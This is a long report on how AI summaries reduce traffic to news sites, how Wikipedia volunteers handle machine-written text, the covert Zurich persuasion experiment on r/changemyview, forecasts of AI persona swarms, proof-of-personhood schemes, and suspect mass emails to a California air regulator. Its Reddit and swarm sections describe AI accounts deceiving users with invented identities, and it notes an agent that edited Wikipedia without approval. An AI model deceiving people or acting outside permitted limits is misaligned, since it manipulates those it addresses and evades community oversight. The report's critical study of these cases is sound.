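Online publishers still rely on readers visiting their sites. Each visit lets them show an advertisement, offer a subscription and learn what readers want. They may lose these opportunities when an AI service answers the reader's question itself, because the reader has less reason to visit.

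### What Craigslist did to local papers

Newspapers have already lost one subsidy, classified advertising, to the internet. Craigslist, a website for mostly free classified advertisements, started in San Francisco in 1995, began expanding to other places in 2000, and served 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. The economist Robert Seamans estimated that newspapers lost $5 billion to Craigslist between 2000 and 2007, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist* (2016).

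Djourelova, Durante and Martin used Craigslist's gradual spread much as Gentzkow had used television's. They followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010 and compared those in counties with Craigslist to those in counties without it. Craigslist reached large places with good internet access first, so they adjusted for population and the number of internet providers. After that adjustment, the date Craigslist arrived was unrelated to local papers' circulation or staffing.

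The researchers also had to separate the effect of Craigslist from the internet's other effects on newspapers. If Craigslist was harming newspapers, those that relied more on classified advertising should have suffered more. The researchers identified these papers by checking which ones employed a classified advertising manager in 2000. Papers with such a manager gave about 35% more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one.

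The papers that relied on classifieds cut about 14% of their jobs listed in an industry yearbook, while the others showed no clear loss. The effect was somewhat stronger among smaller papers. Editors who covered politics were among those who lost their jobs, but the number of sports and entertainment editors did not clearly change. The papers still printed as many pages as before.

Their mentions of the state's members of Congress and congressional candidates also fell by about 30% compared with papers that relied less on classifieds. Mentions of the president and national party leaders did not fall, probably because a paper can take national stories from a wire service but needs its own reporters to cover its local representative. Some readers who had bought the paper for its news stopped reading it, and Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that these readers got more news online or from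 television instead.

Turnout did not change, whereas Gentzkow found that television reduced it. But people became more likely to vote for the same party for president and Congress, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Voters who know little about a local candidate may go by the party label.

Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of newspapers. Like the *Salinas Californian*, the papers it affected kept publishing but did less of their job. AI summaries may do more damage, because Craigslist took one source of income, while a summary can stop readers from visiting the news site, and both advertising and subscriptions depend on those visits.

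### How an article becomes an answer

Google builds its search index with a crawler, a program that copies web pages. Publishers have let it copy their articles for decades because search results send them readers. Since 2024 Google has also used those pages to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that when someone types a question, Google's software estimates whether a summary would add anything and whether it can produce a good one. If so, it retrieves relevant pages and a language model writes an answer based on them, with links to some of the sources. Engineers call this "grounding", which is different from training because training happens before anyone asks the model a question. A newer feature called AI Mode turns the whole search into a conversation, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can also search the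 web and summarise what they find.

Suppose a resident asks whether the council is closing the swimming pool, and an AI summary answers that the council voted five to two to close it in September. The resident then shuts the browser without visiting the website of the local paper, which had the only reporter at the meeting.

Suppose a newspaper gets 100,000 visits a month from search, earns $20 in advertising for every thousand, and sells a $100 annual subscription to one visitor in a thousand. Those visits bring in $2,000 from advertising and $10,000 from new subscriptions. If the newspaper loses 40% of the visits, it loses $800 in advertising and $4,000 in subscriptions. A fee that replaced only the lost advertising would cover a sixth of the total loss. The real proportions vary, but Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) points out that visitors from search are especially valuable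 because they arrive looking for something specific.

### How many visits summaries prevent

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

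These figures do not prove that the summaries kept people from clicking. Google produces summaries more often for some kinds of search than others, and does so for 60% of those that begin with a word such as "who" or "why". People who ask a simple factual question may click less even without a summary. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, and the results may have changed by then.

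An experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some participants, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and closed the gap on the page so that the change wasn't noticeable. In searches that would normally produce an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. Participants were just as satisfied with their searches when the overviews were removed.

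This is the best evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites. It covers desktop users of one browser and all kinds of websites, so the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller.

Google Search sent 40% fewer visitors to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to figures from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That was twice the previous year's decline. Michelle Manafy wrote in *DCN InContext* (2026), the newsletter of the trade body Digital Content Next, that visits from AI services were still far too few to replace the lost clicks.

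Individual companies report similar losses. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology, games and health sites, said that its unpaid visits from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews had displayed the company's pages 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it received. These displays do not all represent lost visits, because many of the people who saw the links would never have clicked on them.

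Some publishers have cut jobs or closed. Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55% in three years, and Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blaming the "decimation of search traffic", according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and a travel blog, The Planet D, shut down after losing 90% of its traffic, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

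### Google's objections and older losses

Google disputes the broader picture. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that the total volume of clicks is "relatively stable", and another senior executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) presents these statements alongside the publishers' figures. Google's statements and the publishers' figures could both be accurate, because the total can hold steady while newspapers lose visitors if people search more often or click more on Reddit and YouTube.

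Google has also claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left immediately. They found no difference between people who saw AI Overviews and people who did not.

Publishers may blame AI for too much of their lost traffic. Business Insider's 55% decline is measured from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared and two years before Google launched AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that news sites' traffic had already fallen in 2023. After May 2024, visits from search fell, but so did direct visits, which summaries on search pages cannot easily explain. Google also changed how it ranks websites in August 2024.

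Agarwal and Sen found that overviews appeared in 42% of searches and reduced clicks by 38% when they did. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks as any others, overviews removed about 16% of all clicks to websites. Publishers lost 40% of their Google visitors in the year to July 2026, and part of the overviews' effect may have come earlier, since they already existed when that year began. AI Mode, chatbots and more frequent overviews may account for some of the difference, as may ranking changes and readers moving to video or losing interest in news. AI probably explains a substantial part of the recent decline, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

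France may soon provide better evidence. Google introduced AI Overviews there only in late July 2026, and OUR(S)'s *Google AI Overviews met les sites d'information en difficulté* reported a sharp fall in the traffic Google sent to news sites. Researchers can now compare French sites with sites in countries where the availability of AI Overviews did not change that summer.

The kind of article also matters. Google has mostly kept summaries away from "hard news", according to Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, quoted in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Google showed live results and news stories instead of AI Overviews. Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* that clicks to news publishers rose eightfold and the click-through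 rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. People also want more than a summary on election night, so the missing overviews may explain only part of the increase.

Political reporting is still at risk. Newspapers also publish recipes, product reviews and travel advice, which attract readers and advertisers, and AI summaries can easily replace these. If those pages lose their visitors, newspapers lose income that helps pay for political reporters. Craigslist published no news, but it damaged reporting in the same way by taking classified advertising from newspapers.

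### How accurately AI assistants convey the news

An AI summary that replaces a visit to a news site does less harm to the public if it is correct. In February 2025 the BBC published a test that found serious problems in how AI assistants handled its journalism. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the test on a much larger scale. For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

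Of the AI assistants' answers, 45% had a significant problem and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results had improved somewhat since the BBC's first test, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

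The 45% figure includes answers that were accurate but had missing or misleading sources, so the share of false answers was lower. The journalists who graded the answers worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience, though anyone can easily check whether a source is missing. A bigger limitation is that the test covered the assistants of 2025, which are now well out of date, and today's may make far fewer mistakes. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly, but no later round on the same scale seems to have appeared.

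More accurate AI answers would help readers but not publishers. People who catch a chatbot making mistakes have a reason to check the original article. If the answers become reliable, that reason disappears and fewer people visit the publisher's site.

### Who would pay for reporting?

Publishers and governments have tried five kinds of remedy, which differ mainly in where the money comes from.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who tends to miss out | Position in late 2026 |
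|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing deals | AI and search companies | Publishers too small to negotiate | About 400 publishers in Google's pilot |
| Copyright suits | AI companies that lose or settle | Papers that cannot afford to sue | US law on AI answers still unsettled |
| Right to refuse AI summaries | Nobody | Papers whose news is available elsewhere | UK rule in force, with full compliance due by March 2027 |
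| Payment for crawling | AI companies that agree to the charge | Papers that depend on Google's crawler | Voluntary, with little public evidence of income |
| Public or charitable funding | Taxpayers, foundations and donors | Places without a willing funder | Nonprofit news growing, US public broadcasting cut |

Licensing brings in money quickly, but mostly for large publishers. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google's pilot includes The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Abu-Fadel cites reports that Google is separately testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen warn that such deals could make publishers financially dependent on Google and do not replace the readers who would have subscribed.

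Copyright suits could force AI companies to pay publishers they have no deal with. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had copied pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission. The settlement leaves open whether a company may use a news article to answer a question. A publisher could argue that the answer replaces the article, and Agarwal and Sen think their experiment may be relevant to that argument.

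Local papers face two further obstacles. Copyright protects the words in an article but not the facts, so anyone may report in their own words that the council voted to close the pool. Suing is also expensive. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024.

Britain has gone furthest with competition rules. In June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI features in search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers withhold a single page or a whole section of a site, and bars Google from lowering their position in ordinary results for doing so. Google must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people use their material in AI features. Google said it would offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan's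 *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

American publishers have had less success with competition law. Abu-Fadel reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google by Penske Media and the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

The British rule lets publishers refuse AI summaries and still appear in search, but it does not require Google to pay them. The CMA hopes that being able to refuse will help publishers negotiate better deals, and says it may take further steps to secure "a fair exchange of value".

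Refusing is a weak threat for a publisher acting alone. If one newspaper withholds its report on a national election, Google can summarise another's, and the newspaper loses its link without getting its readers back. If all of them refused together, the summaries would get worse and Google would have a reason to pay. This is Olson's problem again, but here competitors who agree to refuse together may also break competition law. Governments can make an exception, as Australia did in 2021 when it let news publishers bargain jointly with Google and Facebook.

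Charging for crawling would spare publishers from negotiating thousands of separate deals. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets a site set a price for each page an AI company's crawler requests and block crawlers that don't pay. This works only if AI companies identify their crawlers honestly and want the pages enough to pay. It is least useful against Google, because a newspaper that blocks Google's search crawler will disappear from the search results. The CMA considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, but chose the opt-out controls instead.

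The other remedies all pay for the use of articles, but public and charitable funding can pay for reporters directly. The BBC has used licence fee money to fund about 165 reporters at local news companies. These reporters cover councils and other public bodies, and share their stories with other outlets. Nieman Lab reported in autumn 2025 that nonprofit news was growing in the United States, especially local news.

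However, funders can withdraw or try to influence coverage. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting. A foundation may also care more about one subject than about the council's budget. News organisations are safer with several funders and with multi-year grants that politicians can't cancel after an unwelcome story.

### Do small local papers gain?

A small paper has an advantage over a national one when its reporter was the only person at a meeting, because Google cannot get the story from a rival. Abu-Fadel reports that Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA told the Reuters Institute that small outlets can appear in AI answers when they have information few other sources can provide.

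Appearing in an answer earns a paper little, though, because people rarely click on the sources. Being the only source doesn't give it much bargaining power either. Google could not answer the question about the pool without the local paper, but it would lose little by leaving the question unanswered, while the paper might badly need the traffic. A small paper could use the opt-out for its exclusive reports and leave the rest of its site open to AI, which is free and may bring a few readers back. Licensing and lawsuits will probably do little for it unless publishers can bargain as a group. Of the five remedies, public or charitable money seems most likely to pay for another reporter to cover the council.

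Lazar and Cuéllar's argument implies that AI should hurt weak newspapers most. The Craigslist study suggests that what a newspaper depends on matters at least as much as its size. A small weekly whose subscribers get it by post or email may lose little from AI Overviews, while a large site that relies on product reviews may lose a lot. Many publishers are now investing in newsletters and events to reach readers without a search engine.

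AI also makes some reporting cheaper. In 2024 CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, launched Digital Democracy, a database that uses AI to transcribe California legislative hearings and combines the transcripts with records of votes and donations. Its reporters used the database to show that Democratic legislators hardly ever voted no. They often killed a bill by not voting, which kept them off the record as opposing it. No newsroom could afford to send a reporter to every hearing, and attending one hearing would not have revealed the pattern.

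News organisations can also use AI to rewrite other outlets' reporting, which is even cheaper than using it to find something nobody had reported, as CalMatters did. The Media Copilot, the trade site that published both of Abu-Fadel's articles, drafts such posts with AI before a human editor revises them. One of those articles mainly summarises a column in The Verge. It credits and links to the column, but readers of the summary have less reason to visit The Verge. News sites can therefore come between one another and their readers, as Google does. Publishing AI text without an editor's review is riskier, as Politico found when it lost its arbitration.

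Local newsrooms could copy CalMatters on a smaller scale, since many councils and school boards already post recordings of their meetings. In an hour or two, the lone reporter at the *Salinas Californian* could search a month of transcripts for every mention of police staffing. Finding out why officers were leaving would take longer, because some would talk only to a reporter they had come to trust.

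## Wikipedia and Reddit communities facing machine-written contributions

Wikipedia relies on its readers for volunteers and money. Almost everyone who writes for the encyclopedia read it first, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs its servers, raises most of its money by asking readers for small donations. AI services now answer questions with Wikipedia's text, which keeps some readers away. Wikipedia sells no advertising or subscriptions, so it does not lose money immediately when someone doesn't visit, as a newspaper does, but it may lose a future volunteer. People also submit machine-written articles, which volunteers have to check.

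### How readers become editors and donors

The Wikimedia Foundation estimated in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people a month read Wikipedia on its own site or apps. About 7.7 million people donated in 2023–24, or one for every 200 monthly readers. About 273,000 edited in 2024–25, or one for every 5,500 monthly readers.

Wikipedia editors usually start with a small correction, such as fixing the opening date of a railway station they were looking up. Most people stop there, but a few come back, learn the rules on sources and eventually check other people's changes. Someone who gets the same wrong date from a chatbot sees no edit button or request for donations, and may not know that the answer came from Wikipedia. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) describes the AI version of this cycle as a loop "with a broken social contract".

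If readership fell by 8% and the same share of readers still donated and edited, Wikipedia would lose about 616,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because many of the people who stop visiting only wanted a single fact and were unlikely to donate or edit.

A smaller audience can also discourage people who already edit. When China blocked Wikipedia in October 2005, Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese edition, but they had lost many of their readers. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found in 2011 that these editors cut their contributions by about 43% on average. The smaller audience may not explain the whole drop, because the editors had lost fellow editors too. Wikipedia has also lost a much smaller share of its readers to AI than the Chinese edition lost to the block.

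### Why fewer people visit

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and search summaries, as well as young people looking for information on social video sites. Crawlers and other programs produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Those views use server capacity but bring in no editors or donors. Google historically sent nearly 90% of visitors, and the Foundation's 2026–27 plan describes the loss of visitors from Google as a structural shift.

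*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best estimate of Google's part in this. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. The study compared visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar set. After May 2024, visits to the English versions fell by about 5% relative to the others, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so search visits by Americans may have fallen by as much as 13%. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

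Some volunteers think AI gets too much of the blame. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, cites an estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, and attributes this mainly to younger people scrolling through fragments instead of searching. It presents recruitment as the bigger concern. New registrations dropped from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37%. Figures for only 2016 and 2025 can't show how much of the drop came after ChatGPT appeared.

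Wikipedia's existing editors are still busy. The Signpost reported in June 2026 that the English edition had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. The Wikimedia Foundation was not short of money in its latest accounts either. Its revenue, mostly from donations, rose from about $185 million in 2023–24 to more than $200 million the next year. But the Foundation says Wikipedia is not replacing its most experienced volunteers, such as administrators, fast enough. Wikipedia could work well for years with too few newcomers, as the New York printers' union did with too few apprentices after 1974.

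AI's effect on other volunteer sites depends heavily on why people visit them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that posts on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. A chatbot could answer most of the questions. However, a 2026 study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

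### How Wikipedia's volunteers responded

A few Wikipedia editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 after noticing unnatural writing in articles, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. They compiled a public list of signs, such as promotional adjectives, references to books that do not exist and leftover phrases addressed to a chatbot's user. People sometimes write like this too, so the volunteers advise looking for several signs together and not relying on detection software alone, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*.

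The volunteers also restrained the Foundation. In June 2025 it began testing AI-written summaries of articles, and stopped the same month after editors objected.

That August they adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete a machine-written article immediately if there is evidence that nobody reviewed it. The evidence has to be something other editors can see for themselves, such as an invented reference or a sentence meant for the chatbot's user. Editors normally discuss a deletion for about a week, and a hoax stays online during that time.

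A 2025 Wikipedia guideline barred people from using AI to generate new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors extended the ban to text added to existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). They approved the change 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. One editor told 404 Media that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about language models (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still use AI to polish their own writing, provided it adds no content, and to translate from a language they know well enough to check the result. Reviewers may not punish someone based on writing style alone.

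Wikipedia's rule on automated accounts also covers AI agents. Since 2002, anyone running such an account has needed the community's approval and has had to supervise it. In March 2026, editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing articles without approval. Since September, the editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting. This will catch careless users, but anyone who removes the formatting can avoid the warning.

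The Wikimedia Foundation has been charging AI companies. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text for free if they give credit, so the companies pay for fast, reliable delivery rather than permission. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too. It has also slowed some companies that copy pages without paying, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The Signpost reported that the Foundation also plans to find at least four companies willing to display its content prominently and with proper credit. Fees can make up for lost donations, but only credit and links can send the companies' users back to Wikipedia, where some might start editing.

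### How much machine-written text gets in

Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton made the best-known estimate of AI-generated articles on Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They set their detection software to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, then ran it on nearly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. It flagged about 5%. That figure is more than two years old. About one web page in four contained AI-generated text by August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), but there seems to be no equally recent figure for Wikipedia.

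Wikipedia's own warning labels are a rougher measure. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected every label that marked an English article as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors placed 2,717 in the first fourteen months and 9,165 in the next ten. The rise could come from more machine-written text or from more people looking for it.

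Three of the 797 editors who labelled articles placed about 70% of the labels. A system that relies on three volunteers could collapse if they lost interest or fell ill. The system was becoming less fragile by the end of the study. Between June and September 2026, the busiest editor's share fell from 53% to 25%, and the number of people labelling articles rose from 128 to 163.

*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the Wikipedia volunteers' guide, cites research showing that heavy users of language models correctly judge whether text is machine-written about 90% of the time, so some of the volunteers' labels must be wrong.

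An editor who can identify machine-written articles with 90% accuracy will still make mostly false accusations if few articles are machine-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new articles are, and the editor checks them all. The editor catches 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 of the 950 that people wrote, so about two-thirds of the accusations are false. Editors do better in practice because they mostly examine pages that already look suspicious. Even so, the risk of false accusations is a good reason to delete articles for invented references and not for their style.

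Style is also an unreliable guide because people disagree about what machine writing sounds like. Morgenstern and colleagues asked students in Vermont what made writing seem machine-made, and many mentioned neutrality and a lack of opinion. Wikipedia's editors instead complained of enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Both groups seem to notice writing that does not suit its setting, so a model that learned to write like an encyclopedia would avoid many of the signs editors look for.

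Nobody seems to have measured how quickly editors remove machine-written text. A label on such text only warns readers, and the text can stay up until somebody has time to check it.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own volunteer moderators. In one, r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an earlier study estimating that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. r/changemyview already required people to disclose AI-written comments.

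From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there and posted more than 1,700 comments. Language models wrote several replies to a post, and software chose the one it rated most persuasive. A researcher checked each reply before posting it. Some accounts used only the text of the post. Others also used the poster's age, sex, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the poster's earlier comments. A third group used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The accounts posed as people whose identities suited the argument, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

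In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the ones based only on the post 17%, and the ones in the forum's style 9%. Human comments earned them about 3% of the time, so the researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign people and machines to answer the same posts. Their human average included hurried comments from people who may not have been trying to win a delta, whereas the software posted only its best attempt. The software also invented a traumatic past to win arguments, which most people don't do, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good writing from the effect of lying. People award deltas partly out of courtesy, and a delta does not show that anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

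*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a fairer test, which randomly assigned 900 consenting participants to debate a person or the model. GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had personal information about its opponent, but without that information there was no significant difference. The experiment also shows that researchers can study AI persuasion without deceiving a forum.

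The moderators found out only because the researchers told them in March 2025, after the experiment was over. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication, then told their members in April and listed the accounts. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers in 2024 to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. At first it declined to block publication because it considered the study important and the risk of harm small. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

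### What groups of AI personas could do

The Zurich accounts each argued alone. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a January 2026 policy article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues consider what would happen if such accounts worked together. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision.

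The article documents fabricated news sites and fake videos in recent elections, language models that can persuade people, and software agents that can coordinate. It forecasts what these will do in combination but reports no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to join communities, learn how members talk and create a false impression that most people agree. They also expect operators to fill the web with text so that future AI systems learn from it.

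This is plausible because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could supply dozens of accounts that look like independent people. It is much less certain that the tactic would change many votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to Russia's 2016 influence accounts, and they detected no effect on opinions or voting. People ran those accounts, and did so fairly crudely. A swarm could reach more people with better arguments, but it would still have to get their attention. A small forum or an online residents' group may be more vulnerable than an electorate, because twenty fake members could outnumber the real members who post.

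### Proof of personhood

One defence that Schroeder and colleagues discuss is proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing who that person is. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out how it could work in *Personhood Credentials* (2024).

An issuer, such as a government or a company, first checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning the person's eyes. The applicant's phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a certified secret, without showing which one. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code on that site, so the site can refuse a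 second account or keep out someone it has banned. The code is different on another site, so the two sites can't compare records to track the person.

The credential system limits how many accounts one person can have, but it does not show whether that person wrote what they post. A researcher with one credential could still have pasted AI-written arguments into r/changemyview, though not from dozens of false identities. People could also rent out their credentials. If each rented for $20, a thousand false accounts would cost $20,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

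Privacy depends on how a credential is issued as much as on the mathematics behind it. The issuer may know who applied, and people can't change their eyes if someone steals the scan. This is a serious risk for Wikipedia because repressive governments have imprisoned some of its editors. Requiring a credential also excludes people who can't get one. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and the nearest eye scanner may be hundreds of miles away.

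Dependence on the issuer is harder to solve. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, and a company could change its terms or close. Several issuers would reduce this danger, but one person could then collect a credential from each.

The largest project for verifying that internet users are real people is World, which scans their irises. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it, and it says it has verified more than 16 million people. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete people's data in 2025. The dating app Tinder has tested World's credential in Japan. In March 2026 Reddit said it would ask accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a person runs them, with World as one option. Another option is a passkey, a login that people unlock on their own device. A passkey is more private than an iris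 scan, but someone with ten phones could pass the check ten times. European Union countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These will let people prove facts such as their age, but they won't automatically give every website a way to limit each person to one account.

### Why Wikipedia could detect more than r/changemyview

Wikipedia's editors can often act on a contribution without knowing who wrote it. An article has to cite sources that other people can check, and its public history shows every change. A citation to an invented book is grounds for deletion whether a chatbot, a student or a public relations firm added it.

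In r/changemyview an argument could rest on personal experience, and nobody could check whether the speaker had really been a trauma counsellor. The researchers noted in their draft that no user had raised concerns about AI. Some users may have had suspicions they did not post, because the forum forbids members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith and tells them to message the moderators instead. The rule keeps debates between people civil, but it also stops members from comparing their suspicions in public. Moderators could not see the technical data that link accounts to one another. Reddit could, and Lee said it had detected many of the accounts.

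The two communities also had different powers to respond. Wikipedia's volunteers could write a deletion rule, apply it the same day and stop a Foundation product they disliked. The Reddit moderators could ban accounts once they knew about them, but to stop the paper they had to publicly embarrass the researchers' university. That worked because the researchers were identifiable and answered to an employer and an ethics committee. A political campaign or a foreign intelligence service would not have told the moderators what it had done.

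Better AI will probably widen the difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. If chatbots stop inventing references, Wikipedia's fast deletion rule will catch fewer machine-written articles, but those articles will also do readers less harm. In a Reddit debating forum, a more capable model would generate more convincing false personal stories, which members would be even less likely to detect.

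## Machine-written comments to public agencies

An official who receives an email opposing a new rule usually wants to know whether a real resident sent it, but nothing in the email can prove it. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, and some of the supposed senders later said they knew nothing about the emails.

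### The South Coast emails

The rules would have discouraged gas heaters without banning them. They would have added a surcharge on gas units and set targets for manufacturers to make 30% of their furnace and water heater sales zero-emission by 2027 and 90% by 2036, according to LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances*. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save $25 billion in health costs and about 2,500 lives by 2053.

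Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He hired CiviClick, a Washington company whose software helps campaigns get people to write to officials and which advertises itself as "AI-powered". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded, so the number of messages alone does not show that anything was wrong.

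Other details made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reported for Canary Media that several emails in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address.

It is still unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign in February 2026, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, acknowledged that nobody knew how CiviClick had used AI. Clevinger later denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. Consent matters more to the people named on the emails than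 who or what wrote the messages.

### What five replies can show

The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they had no knowledge of the messages.

Three out of five is 60%, but five people are a very small sample of 20,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares that would not make this result very surprising, runs from about 15% to 95%. If 15% of the emails were false, three or more of five randomly chosen senders would deny writing them about one time in 40. If 95% were false, three or fewer would deny it about as often. For the whole campaign, the interval is about 3,000 to 19,000 false emails.

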